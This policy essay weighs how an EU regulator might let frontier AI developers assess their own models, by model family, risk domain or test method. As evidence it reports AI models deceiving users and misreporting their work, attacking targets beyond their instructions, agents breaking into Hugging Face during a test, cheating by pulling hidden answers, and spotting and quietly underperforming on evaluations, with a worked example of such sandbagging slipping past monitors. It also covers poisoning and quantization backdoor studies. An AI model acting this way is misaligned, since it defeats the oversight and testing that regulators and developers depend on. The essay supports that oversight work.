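If elicitation understates the capability of both models by 20 points, the comparison between them is sound but can't reveal the shared error, so the sibling inherits an assessment that is 20 points too low. If the errors differ, the comparison itself can be wrong. For example, if elicitation understates the reference model by 5 points and the sibling by 15, and the tolerance is 1 point, the sibling can be 11 points more capable than the reference model and still pass.

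### How developers use a sibling's results

Developers were already doing this before EU enforcement began. In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to a model it had launched in May. Anthropic's policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to receive one. To qualify, a model needed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic concluded in an addendum to the Opus 4 system card that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It voluntarily ran a smaller set of tests and kept the safeguards it had used for Opus 4.

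In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted users. It ran its automated alignment assessment, a test for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them cause harm, on Mythos 5. It wrote that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model was the same.

The successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair treats the new model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, largely because the company had treated earlier, weaker models that way. Carrying over a bad result like this is fairly safe, since a mistake only leads to unnecessary safeguards. For the more reassuring conclusion that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, Anthropic ran new tests with specialists.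 But it says it may skip its most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier. Any reassurance about those models would then depend on tests of a related model.

Bad news about earlier behaviour also carried over. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, and attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that it disclosed over the summer.

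### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they belong in one family if any two products do. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users.

Findings about ability should carry over almost perfectly from Mythos 5.1 to Fable 5.1, because safeguards can only hide what the weights can do. Anthropic therefore ran the tests for its main risk thresholds on Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks, which lowered its scores, so several of the reported results come from an earlier copy without the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic calls that copy representative of the final model, which is plausible but also relies on inheritance, in this case between two stages of training.

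Findings about safeguards do not carry over from one model to another. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) for Fable 5.1, but that result does not apply to Mythos 5.1 in any field where the safeguard is switched off. The system card is also inconsistent about Mythos 5.1, describing it in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none.

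Mythos 5.1 inherited some traits of Mythos 5, the previous generation, but not others. Specialists rated the two about equally helpful for biological and chemical weapons work, but their behaviour differed. The newer model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and it was less honest under pressure. But it was also less likely to ignore explicit limits or claim to have finished work it had not done.

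The same system card shows that the ranking of sibling models can depend on how a test is implemented. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about viruses, some with images. On an older implementation, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the updated one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter. But if a rule required the new model to score no higher than the reference model, with a tight tolerance, the choice of implementation would decide which of the two could serve as the other's reference model.

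### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a new test, the company gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Free Press Journal) reports that it did worse than the previous version on two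 safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly name.

If GPT-6.1 Astra is a descendant of GPT-6 Astra, as its name suggests, a family permission would have covered it based on its predecessor's results, which it could not match. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a likely reason for the decline. The new model gave up less often on hard tasks, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it within authorised limits. Any developer improving an agent will want it to be more persistent, so other families could face the same problem.

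OpenAI caught the fault with its own tests, before release and apparently without a regulator's involvement, so the case doesn't show that a developer with a family permission would have released the model. It does show that the alignment tests had to be run again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several suitable tests, including ones for whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when coding or when its search tool is broken. Under the EU rule, known differences in behaviour would have disqualified GPT-6.1 Astra from similar status, but a developer only knows about such differences if it has tested for them, and benchmarks of ability alone would have missed these.

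The reference model's 0% result in OpenAI's test was also open to question. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's test differed from the institute's, so both results can be correct. Even so, relying only on OpenAI's 0% would have given too much reassurance about a sibling model.

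Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training its most capable systems after a pause when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6 Astra had launched about eleven weeks earlier without that rating, so a judgement about one model's ability also did not hold for a later model in the same family.

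### Experiments on how training changes behaviour

Controlled experiments help explain why behaviour is less stable than ability. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When the user in the training examples instead asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

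A regulator that classified this update by its subject would have called it a small change to coding ability and might have tested only cyber offence, but the main damage was in general behaviour. The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers selected. The rate was lower on a broader set, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users would see such answers.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, gives some support to using the model family as the unit of permission. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy picked owls over 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the model generating the numbers was misaligned, and the model trained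 on its output gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models. The effect mostly vanished when the two models had different base models.

So models with a shared base can pass on tendencies to each other through data that looks harmless. A regulator that finds a bad tendency in a model Pellworth used to train the rest of the family has good reason to suspect the others. Finding a good tendency in that model doesn't give the regulator good reason to expect it in the others, because later training can remove it.

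Compression can also make the model customers use behave differently from the one the developer tested. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once compressed. They trained a model to misbehave and worked out the ranges of full-precision weights that would compress to the same values. They then retrained the model to behave well while keeping its weights within those ranges. Because this was a deliberate attack, it gives little evidence of how often ordinary compression causes harm. But it shows that a test on the full-precision model can't guarantee how the compressed version will behave, especially if the developer has something to hide.

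A family permission could reflect this evidence by treating each type of finding differently. Pellworth could reuse an ability finding from its most capable version, tested without safeguards, for weaker versions in the family that have no new tools. It would rerun behaviour tests on every version and safeguard tests on every configuration. Pellworth would still avoid repeating the expensive expert studies, and the regulator would still examine only one application.

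### Engine families and Volkswagen

US regulators have approved related engines as a group for decades. For cars, the unit is the test group, which contains vehicles that are subject to the same emission standards and have engines of similar size with the same number and arrangement of cylinders. The manufacturer tests the configuration it expects to have the worst emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency's certificate covers the whole group for one model year. Heavy trucks and off-road machines have a similar unit called the engine family.

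An AI regulator could copy the worst-case approach. It would have Pellworth assess the model in the family that it expects to be most dangerous, with the best tools and the fewest safeguards, and would let the result cover the rest. But one model may be the worst for cyber offence and another for manipulation, so a family might need two or three test models.

In September 2015 the agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The full emission controls worked only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

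Volkswagen had put such software in several test groups over seven model years, so the fault belonged to the company. Approving each group separately did not help, because cars in every group passed. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. Because certificates expired, regulators could refuse the next one without first proving misconduct. A family permission for AI could expire every year for the same reason. An AI model that recognises tests resembles the Volkswagen software, except that its developer may not know that it recognises them.

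### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs by issuing type certificates, and it can approve a new version of an aircraft by amending an existing certificate. The review then concentrates on the changes and what they affect. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and during development Boeing increased how far it could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

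The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The inherited parts of the aircraft were largely sound, but the danger came from how a new part interacted with them, and a review organised around a list of changes can miss such interactions. The same could happen with AI updates. A browser and a longer working time might each seem acceptable for Pellworth's large model, but an agent with both could do things that neither assessment covered.

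After the second crash, authorities grounded the MAX but let the older 737s keep flying. The FAA could treat them differently because the fault lay in a feature the older aircraft lacked. An AI regulator could do the same with a family permission if the law let it suspend one branch. But if it couldn't tell whether a fault came from an update or from the base the models share, suspending only the updated branch might leave other models with the same fault in use.

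### Stretching the family and choosing its reference model

Pellworth would benefit from keeping new models in a family with a good record. If descent defines the family, Pellworth can keep an old base and put most of its new computation into later training, so the latest model still counts as a relative of a much weaker one. If similarity defines the family, it can choose benchmarks on which its models get similar scores. A regulator could require both a recorded line of descent from the reference model and test results close to that model's.

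Saturated tests make the similarity condition far too easy to meet. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. No later model can score higher, however much better it becomes at breaking into systems. A family permission should not rely on any benchmark on which the reference model scores near the maximum.

A developer choosing its own reference model can also pick the one that suits it best. The Code permits a different reference model for each risk, and a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as one without having completed the Code's full assessment. A developer will want a reference model with high scores and a lenient assessment, because high scores leave the most room for siblings. To prevent this, the regulator could choose the reference model and repeat some of its tests with stronger elicitation, since an error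 in those tests would affect every sibling.

The choice also matters over time, because small steps can add up across models as they do across updates to one model. Suppose a rule allows each new model to score up to 10% more than the previous one. After five generations the score can reach $1.1^5 = 1.61$ times the original, a rise of 61%. Starting from a score of 30, with the threshold of 50 and safety margin of 10 used earlier:

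| Generation | Highest score if compared with the previous model | Highest score if compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 33 |
| 2 | 36.3 | 33 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 33 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 33 |
| 5 | 48.3 | 33 |

The fourth generation in the chain passes 40, where the safety margin begins, and the fifth is close to the threshold. Boeing's 737 grew similarly through successive amendments, from a maximum takeoff weight of about 50 tonnes in the first version to about 82 tonnes in the MAX 8.

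The Code does not make clear whether chains are possible. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which suggests that a model with lighter duties cannot become one. But such a model is also assessed and has a report at the AI Office, and a developer could argue that this is enough. A permission system should state that only a fully assessed model can be a reference model. Anthropic's 2025 policy rightly compared each model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment.

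Whenever a test changes, as the virology test did, Pellworth has to run the fixed reference model on the new version, so it must keep the old weights and the regulator must be able to check them. Pellworth will also eventually want to release a model that scores above the fixed limit of 33. It then has to put that model through a full assessment, and if the regulator accepts the result, that model becomes the new reference model.

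## Permission for each risk domain

A family permission would cover Pellworth's assessments of both biological weapons risk and hacking risk, because they concern the same models. But different people do these assessments, with different tests, and a developer can be good at one and bad at the other. A domain permission lets the regulator rely on the developer only in the domains it assesses well.

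If 15 developers each held permissions in all four domains, the regulator would have 60 permissions to oversee, compared with up to 195 reviews a year under permission for each model. Splitting the EU's 36 evaluators evenly would give each domain nine specialists for up to 15 permissions. However, the regulator would have to make a harder judgement for each permission, as it would when permitting a method. For example, it would have to judge whether Pellworth's cyber team would notice that a future model was dangerous.

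### How developers divide the risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company rates each model separately in each area. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry, and below "High" in self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September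 it had concluded that Astra was. A cyber permission granted in February would therefore have covered a far more dangerous model seven months later. To prevent that, a domain permission could lapse whenever a model reaches a new level.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, and made separate judgements about alignment and about whether the model could automate AI research. It later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, so one set of safeguards already serves several models.

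The two companies draw different boundaries, and neither set matches the EU's. The last column lists the areas that Anthropic evaluated under its Responsible Scaling Policy for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Domain in the EU Code | Closest category at OpenAI | Closest area at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical | Chemical and biological weapons |
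| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | None (it reports cyber results separately) |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement | Automated AI research; high-stakes misalignment |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

The gaps exist partly because OpenAI prioritizes risks that are measurable, among other criteria. A regulator that copied a developer's list could therefore omit risks that nobody knows how to measure.

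OpenAI uses the EU's four domains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet EU and Californian law. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, along with its loss-of-control tiers other than those for self-improvement. Within the weapons domain, OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and concentrates its tests on biology. It points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A single weapons permission would let evidence about viruses support a judgement about nuclear material, so the regulator should limit the permission to what the developer has tested.

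### Cyber: a network is breached or it is not

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and records how far a model gets in attacking them. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result needs little interpretation, and a regulator with the same network and model can repeat the test.

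A success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. In April the model could not finish a second network, Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer copy of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. A regulator that had been reassured by the April failure would have been wrong within weeks.

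Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a substantial success rate. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). A model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail all ten 82% of the time, but an attacker who could try 100 times would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

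AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI went further and had Astra attack a widely used browser, while experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the public release. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets when it tested Astra. Both results can be right because the targets differed, but they show how much a cyber rating depends on what the tester counts as well defended.

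A regulator can therefore confirm that a model can carry out a particular attack and estimate how often it succeeds, but cannot rule out that a model has this ability or predict how many real organisations criminals could harm with it. The regulator will also need a supply of new tests, because the best models now complete nearly all of AISI's longest individual tasks.

### Biology: eight weeks for an unclear answer

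The nearest equivalent in biology is an uplift study in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

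The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with a model did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%), so chance could easily account for the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

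The researchers then pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from cutting people's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them. People with a model were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that it gave them at least some help in getting further.

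With this trial, a regulator could reject a claim that those models typically tripled a novice's chances on such tasks, but could not distinguish a model that didn't help from one that doubled the novice's chances. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk, because models, tools and users' skills keep improving. Two newer models came out during the eight weeks.

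Developers therefore rely mostly on question sets, which are quicker. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80%. But Astra refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. A regulator could recompute both figures and still not know how much further a novice would get in a laboratory with Astra's help. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change Astra's High rating.

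Judgements about new weapons are harder still. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set several of its thresholds for the Critical level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A regulator can check that the developer asked qualified people and reported their answers fairly, but it has no outcome to compare those answers with.

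### Loss of control: tests that the model may see through

For loss of control, there is very little direct evidence about outcomes. Testers instead put a model in an artificial situation and count how often it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and did not treat the low rate as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

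OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is closer to real work than Apollo's scenario, and a regulator with access to the records could repeat it. But the count includes only what the monitor detected. OpenAI later added a note to the results that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

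The problem gets worse as models improve. In OpenAI's framework, one criterion for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety for a more dangerous model. A regulator can refuse permission if it verifies that a model misbehaves in a particular way, but to grant permission it would need to verify that the behaviour is absent, and it has no comparable way to do that.

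A regulator therefore has the most reason to trust self-assessment in cyber, where it could also run the tests itself. Permitting self-assessment there still saves work, because the regulator can repeat a random sample of the tests instead of running them all. Sampling works less well in biology, where a single trial takes months. The regulator has the least reason to trust self-assessment of loss of control, although it most needs help there, and I would not grant permission for it on present evidence.

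### Self-assessment by category in the EU AI Act

EU law already uses categories to decide which providers may assess themselves, though for different products. Article 43 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which have a specific sensitive use such as screening job applicants. In seven of the eight areas of use the Act lists, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider may check its own compliance only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications set by the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify products, must examine the provider's quality management and technical documents. AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws.

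The EU adopted this wording in 2024. Because the duties on high-risk systems have been postponed, no one will be able to tell for some time how well self-assessment works in the seven areas.

The rule for biometrics is the most useful precedent because it makes self-assessment depend on an agreed standard. An AI regulator could likewise grant permissions in a domain only after it had accepted a test that outsiders can repeat. On the evidence above, cyber would be the first domain to qualify.

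But Article 43 does not give permission to individual providers. The Commission can require outside assessment in any of the other seven areas, after considering how effective self-assessment has been and whether notified bodies have the capacity. That decision would apply to every provider in the area, however careful it has been. Under a domain permission, the regulator could stop relying on one developer's assessments and continue relying on its competitors'.

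### Errors that cross domains

The main objection to domain permissions is that some errors affect every domain. If a model recognises when it is being tested and holds back, its scores may be too low in biology, cyber and manipulation. In the Pellworth example at the start, withdrawing the cyber permission after such a fault left nine faulty judgements in force in the other domains.

Recent models recognise tests. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests the figure for Astra was 41.1%, rising to 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Recognition can also change behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested.

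Recognizing a test might also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often suspected that the setting was a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much that affected its behavior. If Astra attacks only when it thinks the setting is simulated, the test overstates the danger. A regulator therefore can't apply one correction for test recognition to every domain.

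The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows a different kind of overlap. OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the company's systems. The agents' hacking ability falls under the cyber domain, and their willingness to go beyond the task falls under loss of control. The test environment's failure to contain them concerns the developer's own security.

Suppose Pellworth held only a cyber permission and its agents acted the same way. Pellworth might have correctly stated in its cyber assessment that the model could break into protected networks. The regulator would then have no error to justify withdrawing the permission, even though Pellworth had plainly misjudged something.

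OpenAI's response also went beyond cyber risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone. The company now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools, and it believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. It is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

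### Would a separate cross-domain assessment help?

Supporters of domain permissions can reply that the regulator should assess shared problems separately. Pellworth would keep its domain permissions only while it also passed an assessment of its test environments, its shared safeguards and its models' tendency to recognise tests.

This would work for safeguards. OpenAI uses the same two-stage monitor for biology and cyber. A fast classifier picks out conversations on either subject, and a second model decides whether to block the answer. The regulator could therefore have experts attack the monitor once and apply the findings in both domains. It could also inspect the test environments directly.

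Test recognition is harder to assess, because evaluators look for it mainly in the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model can complete 54% of the tasks in a test, recognises the test in half of its runs and fails on purpose whenever it does. It scores 27%. An evaluator discards every run in which the reasoning mentions a test, but the model mentions it in only half of the runs where it recognises one. A quarter of all runs disappear. Of those left, a third still contain hidden recognition, so the corrected score is

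$$54\% \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 36\%.$$

With the earlier threshold of 50 and margin of 10, $36 + 10 = 46$, so Pellworth would still classify the model as below the threshold even though it is above it.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But a cross-domain assessment that found no problems would have the same weakness as a loss-of-control test that found none, and every domain permission would depend on that assessment.

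The regulator could instead treat an error in a cyber assessment, where outcomes are clearest, as a warning about the other domains. If Pellworth reported that a model could not take over a certain kind of network and the model later did, the regulator could presume that the cause affected the biology assessment too. Pellworth would have to reassess both domains unless it showed that the fault was only in the cyber tests, for example because they allowed too few attempts. This presumption would have caught the test-recognition fault at Pellworth, provided the regulator learned of the cyber error, but it would miss a shared fault that never showed up in cyber.

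### Moving, narrowing and choosing domains

A developer with permission for only one domain gains by classifying as many risks as possible under it. OpenAI's cyber safeguards cover both criminals who misuse the model and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model that evades its developer's controls also counts as a loss-of-control risk. Pellworth could therefore describe an escaped agent as a cyber matter and assess it under its cyber permission. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, objected that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment. Under that rule, a misaligned model with strong biology skills but weak hacking skills might escape those safeguards. To prevent this, the regulator should define the domains itself and require developers to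 meet the obligations of both domains when a risk fits two.

Developers can also narrow a domain by changing its thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-change tracker ConductAtlas. The threshold is now whether a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may have been one. But a model could greatly help a capable team without replacing its best scientist, and Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Developers also change what a rating means for release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, a limit that its 2025 framework removed. A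 permission should therefore specify the exact wording of the thresholds and treat any change to them as a material change.

Pellworth would also seek permission first in the domains where its own assessments are most lenient, as a bank would with its loan portfolios. The regulator could reduce the advantage of doing so by requiring assessments in all four domains from the start, whether or not they counted towards a legal duty, and by checking a random sample from each before granting any permission. Leniency would be easiest to find in cyber, where an independent team can rerun an attack. In biology, a developer's assessments could be too lenient for years before a trial was large enough to show it.

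## Permission for each assessment method

A method permission covers one fixed procedure, which the developer can use on any model and in any domain. Under a permission for its agent-task method, Pellworth could assess its next model for both cyber offence and loss of control without applying again. Under a domain permission for cyber offence, Pellworth could replace all its cyber tests and still be covered.

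### What the regulator would approve

Two competent teams that apply an approved method to the same model should reach the same conclusion, so the method has to leave little to their discretion. For the agent tasks, the permission might specify:

| Part of the method | What the permission fixes | Pellworth's version |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | The exact tasks, and how to replace them | 200 agent tasks, half of them unpublished |
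| Elicitation | Tools, prompts, computing time, number of attempts | Browser and code execution, ten attempts per task, refusal training removed |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and how to treat crashes, refusals and cheating | A refusal counts as a success |
| Decision rule | How scores become a conclusion | Below the threshold if the score plus 10 is less than 50 |
| Range of validity | Which models the method can judge | Models that have only the tools the tasks exercise |

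The last row matters most to the regulator, which approves the method before many of the models exist.

EU bank law already describes permission in similar terms. Under Recital 7 (an explanatory paragraph) of the 2014 rules on model changes, supervisors' permission relates to "methods, processes, controls, data collection and IT systems". Banks were unsure what this left out, and the EBA answered in the same March 2026 report that revised the tiers of model change. A bank can run its current loans through an approved rating system, or make new loans of a type the system already rates, without treating the new data as a change to the model. Changes to inputs that affect only the capital formula, such as a loan's maturity or a borrower's annual sales, also fall outside the rules. But the rules do cover changes to how the bank develops and calibrates its models, including the reference data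 it uses.

For AI, testing a new model with an approved method would be like rating a new loan, and would not need a decision from the regulator. Replacing the tasks in the test set would be like changing the reference data, and would need notice or permission. The comparison is weakest for new models, where the regulator would save the most work. A new company loan resembles thousands of earlier ones whose outcomes the bank knows, while a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could. The EBA's exemption covers only the types of loan the system already rates, and the method's range of validity has to limit the exemption for AI models in the same way.

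### Where published errors came from

A method permission groups errors well only if a fault in the method distorts the results for many models. Several measurements published in 2026 show how much of a result can come from the method, each for a different part of the method.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. For example, in one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The model's attempts were the same in each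 case, so the differences came entirely from scoring.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That was reasonable for an adviser, but a permission would need a stricter rule. If the approved method gives no usable answer, the default obligation should apply, because the regulator has not examined the substitute evidence. A safety regulator might also reject METR's usual scoring, since a model that can steal a hidden answer has shown a skill that matters for cyber risk.

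A statistical mistake caused the errors that METR (2026) described in March. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure penalized large values of $\beta$, which made every curve slightly too flat. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is then $4^{1/\beta}$ hours, which is 4.7 hours if $\beta = 0.9$ and 5.7 hours if $\beta = 0.8$, so the flatter curve alone raises the horizon by about a fifth.

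Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The penalty had tended to make weak models' horizons too short. A regulator that checked this method only on older models would have found little wrong, so whenever it permits a method, its checks should include the strongest model the permission covers.

A better performance can also produce a lower score on METR's curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the perfect record on short tasks let the curve fall more steeply.

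Faulty test sets caused the trouble with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had serious faults, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed.

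Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for certain tasks, so each had probably seen those tasks in training.

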